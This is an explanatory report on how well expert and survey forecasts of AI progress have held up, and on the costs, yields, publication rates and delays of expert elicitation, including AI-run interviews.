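| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
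| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents' benchmark forecasts were slightly too cautious overall. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Critics might accuse these respondents of believing the hype, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and the survey's organisers had recruited mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on X.

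The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and was already out of date. The forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion. That would still have been well short, because revenue grew 4.8 times.

The forecasters also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. This is weak evidence about their accuracy, because there were only three questions and all depended on one company's decisions.

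### How have AI Impacts' milestones turned out?

The 2016 survey of AI researchers included forecasts of when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Levermore (2023) checked them in February 2023, six and a half years later. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so Levermore used the forecasts of what would be feasible within five and a half years. These implied that about nine tasks should have been done by February 2023, and ten had been. Some of the judgements were subjective, and Levermore thought the true number could be anywhere from seven to 15.

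The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29). As of early 2023, there was therefore no sign that their forecasts were generally too slow or too fast.

The forecasters were much less accurate about which tasks AI would achieve first. AI had achieved only four of the eight tasks they gave at least an even chance. The other four were playing StarCraft, Angry Birds and Atari games to the required standard, and folding laundry. AI achieved six tasks earlier than expected, including writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The errors roughly cancelled out because AI progressed faster than forecast in language and code and slower in games and robotics.

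The score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by expecting AI to achieve nine of the 32 tasks and giving each the same 28% chance. But Levermore found that randomly swapping the dates between tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so the researchers' order was better than chance. Levermore's method also rounded many probabilities down, which probably made the researchers' score worse than it should be.

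The next survey forecasts can be checked in 2028. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do several tasks by then, including building a payment-processing website without human help (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

One later forecast already looks far too slow. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved a Millennium problem, though mathematicians may need years to check the proof. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That forecast looks much better, perhaps partly because help from AI also counts.

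### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what company leaders predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

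The table shows some of the forecasts he used. The third is from *AI 2027*, the scenario that Field and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

| Forecast | Whose | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | His own | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | His own | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
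| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Frontier AI revenue, end of 2026 | His own | $225 billion | Open, possibly too high |

Todd reports a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53%, while FRI reports 33%. On a 15-problem test, those scores correspond to eight and five correct answers. Todd may have used a later result or a different set of problems, but his forecast was too low either way.

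One LEAP panelist scored five of his own formal forecasts from the panel. Three were within the range he had given, and the other two greatly underestimated the pace of progress. Of the less formal predictions in his March 2025 article, he judged about three to be on track and three or four to be too slow. He openly acknowledges his mistakes, including giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

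The comparison is useful but not neutral, because Todd chose the forecasts and graded his own predictions along with everyone else's. He didn't compare the groups on the same questions or use a common scoring rule, so the ranking is partly a matter of judgement. Several forecasts were also for dates that had not yet arrived, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates.

His explanation for the errors is more persuasive than the ranking. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether that would last. Many of his forecasts were halfway between the old and new trends, and the faster one continued. He also realised that he had been wrong to expect benchmark scores to rise by a constant number of points. Low scores often grow exponentially, so a score that rose from 2% to 4% in six months may reach 8% in the next six.

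### Are experts systematically too slow?

Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2022 have mostly been too low. Tournament participants and LEAP's experts both underestimated scores by a lot, and the 2025 survey did so slightly. But these errors don't amount to dozens of independent observations, because most of the questions were about mathematics, programming and other tasks with clear answers, at which recent systems have improved especially fast. According to Epoch AI, scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey also tend to rise together.

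Changes in the forecasts give some indirect evidence that forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in December 2024. If the first forecast had held, the wait would have fallen by only about eight years. Forecasters who take account of everything they know should move their dates later about as often as earlier. But the biggest change came around the release of ChatGPT, so it may reflect one big surprise, and nobody yet knows whether the newer date of 2042 is closer to the truth than the original 2061.

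Better scores also don't necessarily lead to equal progress in the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and none have appeared. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the people who predicted rapid AI progress were right, and asks why there has been so little disruption. Revenue is an important exception because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it, but it measures what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

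In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes him explaining why this was "way early". Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his view of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. He says AI is now replacing that part of the work. Hinton correctly identified a task that AI would learn, but he expected it to replace the profession too soon.

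Some company leaders have predicted faster AI progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, had graded five predictions by August 2026 and marked four as failed. Besides Hinton's, these were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The verdict on Altman is debatable, because programmers were already using agents such as Claude Code in 2025. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. But Musk's failed prediction is enough to show that more optimistic forecasts aren't always more accurate.

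In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that forecasts of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark", but he doesn't score any forecasts. Many predictions of AGI by 2030 or later can't be shown wrong yet, but predictions of AGI by 2025 or earlier count against the people who made them.

### Did expertise or forecasting skill matter more?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts predicted the tournament's four AI outcomes more accurately than superforecasters did, but that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations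 below the median participant. This comparison doesn't show whether knowledge, practice or effort explains the public's lower accuracy.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. Taking the median of participants' answers improved it by about one standard deviation. But the median forecast didn't beat a simple formula that extended current trends, and individual forecasters didn't even beat one that assumed nothing would change. These formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who assumed no progress in AI would have done badly, because much did change there.

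Superforecasters no longer consistently expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for advanced AI was 2060, compared with 2046 among nine domain experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a median of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and experts gave 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The surveys used different people and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show how much anyone's forecasts changed, but the newer results make the tournament a poor reason to assume that superforecasters now underestimate the pace of progress.

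### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

The tournament's experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters and more accurate about its early progress. But FRI found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the results don't show that people who worry more are better judges of the risk.

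This test might not reveal a connection even if there is one, because many of the 38 questions were about climate technology or weapons, and nearly everyone missed the same AI results. The 2025 survey is a more direct test because most of its questions were about AI. In that survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

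Forecasters with very different HLMI dates can predict benchmark scores equally well because they may disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ partly over how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level machines. We can't tell which of them is right from how well they predict next year's scores.

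A forecast can also be right about what drives AI progress but give a doubtful date. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated when developers would have enough computing power for AGI, using comparisons such as the human brain's computing capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing that more computing power would drive AI progress, but considers its central date in the 2050s about 20 years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so that judgment relies on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. By 2022, Cotra had moved her date to 2040, and she later finished third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey.

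The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

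## What does expert elicitation cost, and what does it yield?

Interviewing eight colleagues for an hour each takes eight hours of their time, while formal elicitations at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have cost between $200,000 and $2 million each. Expert forecasts about AI have a mixed record, and simple trend formulas are sometimes as accurate, so the answers may not be worth the time and money.

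### Four kinds of cost

An elicitation uses up experts' time, staff time, money for payments, and goodwill, meaning experts' willingness to help the next time someone asks.

Experts' time is the easiest input to estimate. Vael Gates held 97 interviews with AI researchers, which would take 65 to 97 hours at 40 to 60 minutes each. Research Outreach, a science magazine, describes a two-day workshop in 2017 at which 48 experts estimated how 33 pathogens reach people in the United States. If each day lasted eight hours, the workshop took 768 hours of experts' time, about 8 to 12 times as much as the interviews.

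Giving numbers is also tiring. In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) advise limiting sessions to half a day and say that fatigue sets in after two hours. In the nuclear safety studies they reviewed, 98 experts gave 20,461 answers, or about 209 each. At two minutes per answer, each expert would have needed about seven hours.

Staff spend most of their time on work the experts never see. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) divides a study into 15 steps, and the session with the experts is the tenth. Before it, staff have to define the problem, choose the experts, write at least ten test questions for each subfield, and hold a trial run. Afterwards they combine the answers, check how much the result depends on any one expert or test question, and write up the study. Most of the 45 panels in the 2008 review took one to three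 person-months.

The EPA task force gives much longer times. Its estimates for defining the problem, hiring a contractor and selecting experts add up to 11 to 20 months before anyone answers a question, though some steps can overlap. Hetes, the task force's co-chair, writes in the slides *Challenges for Policy Makers and Practitioners* that most elicitations cost over $100,000 and take more than a year. The EPA's costs are probably higher because it uses contractors and because regulations attract close scrutiny. Its dollar figures date from 2011 or earlier, so the same work would cost more today.

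Payments to experts are rarely published. AI Impacts pays its survey respondents $50 each. If all 2,052 people who responded in December 2024 took the money, the total was $102,600, or about $65 for each of the 1,580 usable responses.

Experts' goodwill can't be measured in money, but the number of invitations a study sends gives some idea of how much it uses. Field and colleagues sent about seven invitations for every interview they held. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, according to Portfolio.hu, and analysed 1,580 responses, or about 8%. Its response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023. Researchers may be getting tired of surveys, but this is hard to confirm without hearing from those who didn't respond.

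The EPA task force points out that people who take part in an elicitation can't peer-review it, so in a small field, a large panel may leave few qualified people to check the result.

Scoring the experts could also damage goodwill. Baret and colleagues warn that performance weights can alienate people, while Cooke and Goossens tell worried clients that experts "actually like it". Experts who dislike being tested probably decline to take part, so if those who accepted liked it, that is only weak evidence that experts in general would.

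The table collects the documented figures. "Missing" means that there is no figure to cite, not that the cost was zero.

| Method and example | Experts' time | Staff time | Payments to experts | Requests and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interview series (Field and colleagues) | 17 to 25 hours in total | Missing | Missing | 182 asked, 25 took part |
| IDEA panel (SaferAI's ransomware study) | Up to a month of part-time work | Missing | Missing | 43 asked, 9 took part |
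| Classical-model panel (45 studies) | Sessions of up to half a day | Mostly 1 to 3 person-months | Missing | Number asked missing, about 12 per panel took part |
| Mass survey (AI Impacts, December 2024) | About 15 minutes each, 513 hours in total | Missing | $50 each | 19,874 asked, 2,052 responded |
| Tournament (FRI, 2022) | Missing | Missing | Missing | Number asked missing, 169 took part |
| Structured debate (FRI, 2023) | Median of 80 hours for sceptics, 31 for concerned participants | Missing | Missing | Number asked missing, 22 took part |

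The missing staff time matters most for interviews, which seem to need very little work if you count only the conversations. If each hour of conversation requires five more hours for recruiting, preparing, correcting the transcript and coding, staff would spend 390 to 580 hours on 97 interviews, or 10 to 15 working weeks.

### What counts as yield?

An elicitation yields what people know or do differently because of it, such as a new hypothesis, an estimate that changes a decision, a better question or a corrected error. Even a study that collects thousands of answers may yield none of these.

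Earlier examples show that the yield varies. Owen's interviews suggested that researchers who disagreed about automation might still agree about what AI systems will be able to do, a hypothesis that others can test. FRI's interviews for conditional trees produced more informative questions than the popular ones on forecasting platforms. In the Great Barrier Reef study, discussion led one participant to correct an estimate that was a hundred times too high.

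Estimates that clearly changed a decision are harder to find. Colson and Cooke describe a study of the Great Lakes that came close. The St. Lawrence Seaway lets ocean-going ships into the lakes, and the ships have brought invasive species. Economists could easily calculate how much the Seaway saves in transport costs. But nobody could observe what fishing in the lakes would be like if the ships had never come, so researchers asked nine experts. Each expert answered 13 test questions and 41 questions about the lakes with and without the invasive species.

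The researchers weighted the experts by performance and estimated the damage at about $138 million a year. Extrapolating over 50 years, they estimated that preventing future invasions would avoid more than $1.45 billion in losses, while keeping the Seaway open would save $1.41 billion in transport costs. These totals are too close to justify closing the Seaway, especially as the experts were very unsure about the largest loss, which was to sport fishing. Their median estimate for it was $106 million a year, with a 5% chance of more than $800 million. But the study strengthened the case for cheaper measures, such as having ships exchange ballast water in the deep ocean, which would pay for themselves sooner than closure.

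Colson and Cooke credit the study with allowing "a more robust discussion" of policy, which is useful but less valuable than a better decision. The researchers also had to leave wildlife viewing out of the total because the experts' ranges for it were extremely wide.

Before paying for an elicitation, a team can work out how likely it would have to be to change the decision:

$$q = \frac{C}{G}$$

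Here $C$ is the cost of the elicitation, $G$ is the gain from changing the decision, and $q$ is how likely the elicitation must be to change the decision in order to break even. If a better regulation would save $20 million, a $200,000 elicitation breaks even with a 1% chance of leading to it, and a $2 million elicitation with a 10% chance. If the better of two research grants is worth only $50,000 more than the other, neither elicitation can pay for itself, but a few calls costing $2,000 would need only a 4% chance of changing the choice.

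Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful result either. In one study that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, experts predicted the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange after each day's close. Their scores on the usual measures were excellent, but they did no better than a forecast based on historical averages. The closing price presumably already reflected anything they knew. A team should therefore check what a simple formula predicts before consulting experts.

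### How much does an hour buy?

Yields per hour can only be compared roughly, because the methods produce different things and most staff hours are unknown. The closest comparison is between FRI's two searches for cruxes. For the conditional trees, 24 interviews of about an hour each led to 75 forecasting questions, or about three per hour. In the adversarial collaboration, the 22 participants and the organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. If the median hours were typical, the participants spent about 1,200 hours in total, or about five hours per possible crux.

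By this count, the interviews were about 15 times as productive, but it leaves out the time FRI staff spent rewriting the interviewees' answers. The adversarial collaboration also provided evidence, which separate interviews couldn't, that people who understand each other's arguments can still disagree about AI risk.

Panels take many hours to produce a few considered numbers. SaferAI's nine experts had to give 900 estimates for one of its nine cyber models. Murray and colleagues tried simulated experts for the other eight, partly because critics often say that this kind of risk assessment doesn't scale. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre acknowledges that formal elicitation can take more time and money than informal judgement, but argues that it leads to a deeper understanding of the issues. That is plausible if the team records the experts' reasons and someone reads them.

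Teams can waste experts' time by asking the wrong questions. In a study of space debris, the test questions were about how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures, so they assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. According to Cooke and Goossens, the experts had no relevant knowledge. A trial run with one or two experts might have revealed the problem.

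The format of a question also affects how long it takes to answer. An expert who ranks 20 items by comparing every possible pair has to make 190 comparisons. Ranking the 60 security projects listed by RAND and Irregular this way would take 1,770. Asking for one best guess per question is much faster, and Cooke and Goossens accept in their guide that such guesses will always have a place in "the realm of the quick and dirty".

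In a survey, each extra response adds less precision than the one before. If about half of a random sample holds some view, 400 responses give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and 1,580 give about 2.5. At $50 each, the additional 1,180 responses cost $59,000. The larger sample doesn't reduce errors caused by the wording of the questions, but it lets a team ask more questions or try several wordings on different people.

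### Why do the first few interviews teach the most?

Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which more interviews add few new themes. Common themes come up early, so later interviews mostly repeat them.

Suppose there are 20 themes to discover. Each interviewee has a 50% chance of mentioning each of ten common themes and a 10% chance of mentioning each of ten rare ones. The expected number of new themes in interview number $n$ is:

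$$10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5^{\,n-1} + 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{\,n-1}$$

| Interview | New themes | Themes heard so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5th | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| 10th | 0.4 | 16.5 |
| 25th | 0.1 | 19.3 |
| 97th | Almost none | 20.0 |

The first five interviews reveal more than two-thirds of the themes, and the next five add fewer than three new ones. Real interviews are less regular, but the pattern should hold whenever some themes are much more common than others.

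The themes still missing after ten interviews are almost all rare, but a rare theme can be the most valuable. For example, only one person in the field may have tried an approach that failed. To find such knowledge, a researcher should choose the next interviewee based on what that person has worked on, instead of just adding interviews. Doing more interviews makes more sense for comparing groups, such as academics and company researchers.

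Interviews can also seem to reach saturation because the interviewees all know one another. The Cooke and Goossens guide recommends finding experts by asking each one who else knows the subject, then asking those people the same question, until no new names appear or the group is varied enough. If members of two schools of thought never recommend each other, the list can stop growing before it includes anyone from the second school. Calling a few people with other employers or opposing views is a quick way to check for this before stopping.

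Interviewers who revise their questions as they go, as McLean did, may give later interviewees a better chance to say something new. This can partly make up for the falling yield.

### Can language models do the interviewing?

Interviews would take much less staff time if software could conduct them. For *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built a free tool in which a language model interviews people by text chat. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions based on a sociology guide to interviewing. The model has to ask open questions, follow up on unclear answers, ask for concrete examples and never suggest an answer. The last rule should prevent leading questions like those in AI Impacts' interview with Rohin Shah.

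In a first test, sociology PhD students graded 20 interviews on subjects such as careers, housing and voting. Each interview received two grades, on a scale where 3 meant it matched the work of an average human expert using text chat and 5 meant it matched the best. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview got a 5. The graders often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.41 between the two grades for the same interview.

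A second test included human interviewers, who were PhD students or recent graduates. Eight other sociology students graded the transcripts without being told who or what had conducted each interview. The table shows the average grades they gave, first compared with what an expert could achieve by text chat and then face to face.

| Interviewer | Compared with text chat | Compared with face to face |
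|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each kind of interview received only 15 to 17 grades, so the small differences between AI voice interviews and face-to-face human ones could easily be chance. AI voice interviews did clearly better than human text chats, but the human interviewers were probably more used to talking than typing. The graders also only read transcripts, so they couldn't judge tone of voice.

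Respondents mostly reacted well to being interviewed by an AI. In a study of 466 Americans about what gives life meaning, most found the conversation natural, and they wrote 142% more words than people who typed answers into a box. They also raised subjects the researchers might not have listed, such as pets, which came up as often as religion. Some of the French voters interviewed before the 2024 election preferred the AI because they thought it wouldn't judge them.

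Longer answers aren't always better. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Cuevas and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with an AI interviewer than with one that asked everyone the same follow-up questions, but their answers were no richer. In Geiecke and Jaravel's own study, however, sociologists judged that the AI interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views than the typed answers did.

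It is unclear how far these results apply to AI experts. The respondents were members of the public talking about their own lives and opinions, so the interviewer needed little subject knowledge. In an interview about AI risk, the interviewer may have to notice that "avoiding shutdown" can mean two different things, or that an answer contradicts a recent result. Today's models can draw on far more machine learning knowledge than GPT-4o could, and might do this better than a human generalist. To find out, researchers could randomly assign AI experts to human and AI interviewers and have other specialists grade the transcripts.

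Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. The tool sends each answer to the company that runs the language model, and an expert at one AI company may not want to discuss unpublished work through a competitor's system. Geiecke and Jaravel say that researchers can adapt the code to use a model on their own computers, which would avoid this problem.

Senior researchers may also be less willing to give an hour to a chatbot than to a colleague who can tell them something in return. But the academics who feared looking foolish if they talked about an intelligence explosion might speak more openly to software. For now, AI interviewers are probably most safely used to ask follow-up questions in surveys that would otherwise offer only an empty text box.

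### When is each method worth buying?

A few calls are the best choice when a team doesn't yet know what to ask, or when the decision is small or easy to reverse. They are also the natural way to learn what a particular person knows but hasn't published. Five or six calls to people from different circles will probably bring up most of the common arguments, but they can't show how many experts agree with each one.

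A panel makes sense when a specific decision depends on a specific number, better data won't arrive in time, and a mistake would cost far more than the panel. The EPA task force adds that the problem should be more technical than political and that the people affected should see the method as legitimate. It advises against an elicitation if plenty of data already exist and experts largely agree on them, or if the estimate isn't critical to the decision.

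The task force also warns against saving money by leaving out the steps that control bias, since they are much of what makes formal elicitation better than cheaper methods. A team that can't afford those steps would usually do better to call a few experts and describe their answers as informal opinions. In AI research, a panel is easiest to justify for questions about the next year or two, because organisers can write relevant test questions for them.

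A survey is the right method when the question is how common a view is, or how it is changing, and a reasonable list of the relevant people exists. Several hundred responses are usually enough for one question, so a team with more money should spend some of it on testing the wording and following up with people who didn't respond. A bigger survey is unlikely to give a more accurate forecast of when HLMI will arrive.

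Tournaments are worth the effort when many of the questions will resolve soon and someone plans to use the results to choose forecasters for later work. If every question is about 2050, the organisers will pay for the forecasts long before they can score any of them.

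## How often are the findings published?

Nobody can calculate an overall publication rate for expert elicitation about AI without a list of all the work done, including calls that were never written up and studies that were abandoned. Some organisations and researchers have said roughly how many conversations they held, and the share they made public ranges from 11% to nearly all. Those who give such figures probably care more about openness than most, so the typical share may well be lower.

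### How GiveWell got people to agree

GiveWell researches charities and recommends the best ones to donors. In its early years it worked mainly from documents, but as it became better known, more experts agreed to talk to its staff. It wanted to publish conversation notes, which are edited summaries of interviews that the interviewee has approved. GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations*, a blog post from about 2012, describes the trial and error this took.

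At first, staff sometimes wrote up a useful call and then asked the other person for permission to publish, offering them a chance to edit the text. Some people agreed, but a couple complained that they had spoken frankly because nobody had mentioned publication, and said something like "now I feel ambushed".

GiveWell therefore started asking in advance, usually in the email scheduling the call. Staff promised that interviewees could read the notes, remove anything confidential, make other changes, or refuse publication. Staff also asked to record the call for internal use so they could concentrate on listening.

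Most interviewees disliked the idea of putting a recording online, although the economist William Easterly agreed to it. Full transcripts were unpopular because interviewees had to read and correct so much text. Short notes on the main points usually needed few changes, especially once one staff member specialised in writing them.

After these changes, the "vast majority" of GiveWell's conversations led to public notes, though GiveWell doesn't give a number. It is unclear how well the procedure would work for AI. Charity leaders may be glad to have their views on a charity evaluator's website, but employees of AI companies have little to gain from publication and could lose their jobs.

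### Why Open Philanthropy published less

Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and became a large funder of AI safety work, started with the same habit. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director writes that around 2014 staff published notes from "nearly every conversation" with experts, but that this "didn't scale well". The director joined only in 2024 and gives no count, so "nearly every" may be an exaggeration.

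By 2016, the organisation had already become less open. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that its reasons for making grants had become harder to share. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why the risks of advanced AI were a good cause for philanthropy, and many other people had helped. The posts still only outlined the reasoning, which was based on many long conversations with experts.

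Meanwhile the benefits of publishing had fallen. Readers who saw only an outline rarely had useful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied on specialists for feedback. Publishing was also risky in controversial areas. Opponents of a policy could use a detailed write-up to anticipate what a grantee would do next. On AI, Karnofsky worried that some people would see the organisation as alarmist and anti-technology, and others as obsessed with technology.

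Open Philanthropy continued to publish conversation notes when staff thought they would be interesting or helpful and the interviewee was comfortable with this. But grantmaking staff tended not to publish their conversations with close contacts, which were sometimes sensitive and hard to follow without much context. They were more likely to publish when they had made a few calls about a single question. Outsiders therefore had less access to the advice the funder probably relied on most than to what it learned from people it barely knew.

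Another, less flattering explanation is that an organisation benefits more from openness when it is an outsider hoping for information than when insiders are already willing to talk to it. Karnofsky later accepted that this was part of the reason, though he thought the other drawbacks of openness mattered more.

His argument about feedback is weaker for studies that publish enough detail to check. Outside readers noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute had misdescribed a 23% figure (as recorded in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*) and that a benchmark it had relied on was small. They didn't need inside knowledge of the institute's thinking to find either problem.

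Openness also has benefits that the publisher doesn't see. One reader told Karnofsky that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved them months of work. If a writer spends 70 hours on a report that saves 50 people two hours each, publication saves more time than it takes, but the writer spends all 70 hours. Organisations that consider only the effects on themselves will therefore publish too little.

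### How many AI interviews become public?

AI Impacts recorded its 2019 conversations about AI safety without planning to publish them, and later let the interviewees edit the transcripts. Rohin Shah added the note explaining which risks his answers covered. When a reader asked for the audio, AI Impacts refused because people can't edit a recording in the same way. The published text is therefore closer to what the interviewees wanted to say than to what they said at the time, which is probably better for understanding their views but worse for studying how the interviewer influenced them.

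Vael Gates initially released transcripts of 11 out of 97 interviews with AI researchers, or 11%. The other 86 interviews were part of a university study with an ethics review, and Gates announced in advance that those transcripts would stay private. Two interviewees later let Gates publish their transcripts under their own names. Gates also described themes from the larger group in a talk, so more of the findings are public than the share of transcripts suggests.

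Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2026. It has published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded, according to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It may still release the rest.

AI Impacts has published results from all four rounds of its survey of AI researchers, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists them together. Survey results are easier to publish than interviews because nobody has to approve a quotation.

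| Collection | Held | Public | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 97 interviews | 11 at first | Anonymised transcripts |
| Palisade Research | 22 interviews | 12 so far | Videos with names |
| AI Impacts survey | 4 rounds | 4 | Group results |

The unpublished share limits what a reader can infer. Suppose a researcher held $n$ interviews and published $m$ of them, and $k$ of the published interviewees hold some view. The share of all interviewees who hold it is then somewhere in this range:

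$$\frac{k}{n} \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \frac{k + (n - m)}{n}$$

If six of Palisade's 12 published interviewees held a view, the share among all 22 could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If five of Gates's first 11 held it, the share among all 97 could be anywhere from 5% to 94%. A table of how many people held each view would give the exact shares without releasing more transcripts.

AI developers also consult outside experts, and may summarise what they heard in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Such a summary is hard to assess unless readers know how many experts took part, what they were asked and how much they disagreed. If the individual answers aren't published, people outside the company can't tell whether the panel was unanimous or narrowly split.

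### How long does it take?

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group ran the survey in October 2023 and released the results in early January. The next round took seven times as long, although its questions were almost the same.

| Study | Answers collected | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April and May 2026 | June 2026 | Weeks |
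| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months |
| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | March 2026 | About 6 months |
| MIT's Delphi study | Late 2025 | June 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months |

Some people needed the results before they were published. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked forum users for recent surveys on extinction risk in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, because the others they knew of were a few years old. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts had already held the answers for about seven months. At the end of October, Grace still described the results as "coming soon!", and they appeared almost a year after that.

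Portfolio notes that the data were more than 18 months old on publication but says this doesn't make them less important. That is fair for the trend in researchers' opinions since 2016, but harder to defend for the forecasts. The survey's median date of around 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem became public in the same month that OpenAI claimed to have solved one.

Interviews can also become outdated before publication. McLean usually wrote up the conversations with AI safety experts one to four months after they took place, but took a year to write up one early interview, and warns that people may have changed their minds. In the interviews, experts compared human-level AI with the models of the time, such as GPT-4, so readers need the date of each interview as well as the date of the report.

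### What is lost when findings stay private?

When findings aren't published, the most obvious loss is repeated work. McLean wanted to record opinions that existed only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". Anyone outside those conversations has to ask the experts for a call. If ten teams each interview the same 20 experts for an hour, the experts spend 200 hours in total. If the first team published notes that answered half of the other nine teams' questions, the experts would spend 90 fewer hours.

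Private conversations also lead to public claims that readers can't check. When AI Impacts published its interview with Shah, it described his estimate of a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra effort as unusually high. A reader pointed out that the post gave no evidence of what other safety researchers thought, and worried that people would adopt a gloomier view because they believed experts held it, and that others would then defer to those people. The author replied that the claim was a personal impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were concerned about AI risk.

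In the same discussion, Shah said that he might have given 80% or 95% at another time of day or with slightly different wording. This is useful to know because others quote his figure as if it were stable. If the figure had appeared only in a private memo, probably no one would have asked him about it.

Unnamed insiders are harder to question. A headline like TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* could be based on five conversations or two hundred. Some of those employees may be right, and may have good reasons to stay anonymous. But two reports based on anonymous staff could have relied on the same few people, and a reader who treated the reports as independent would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

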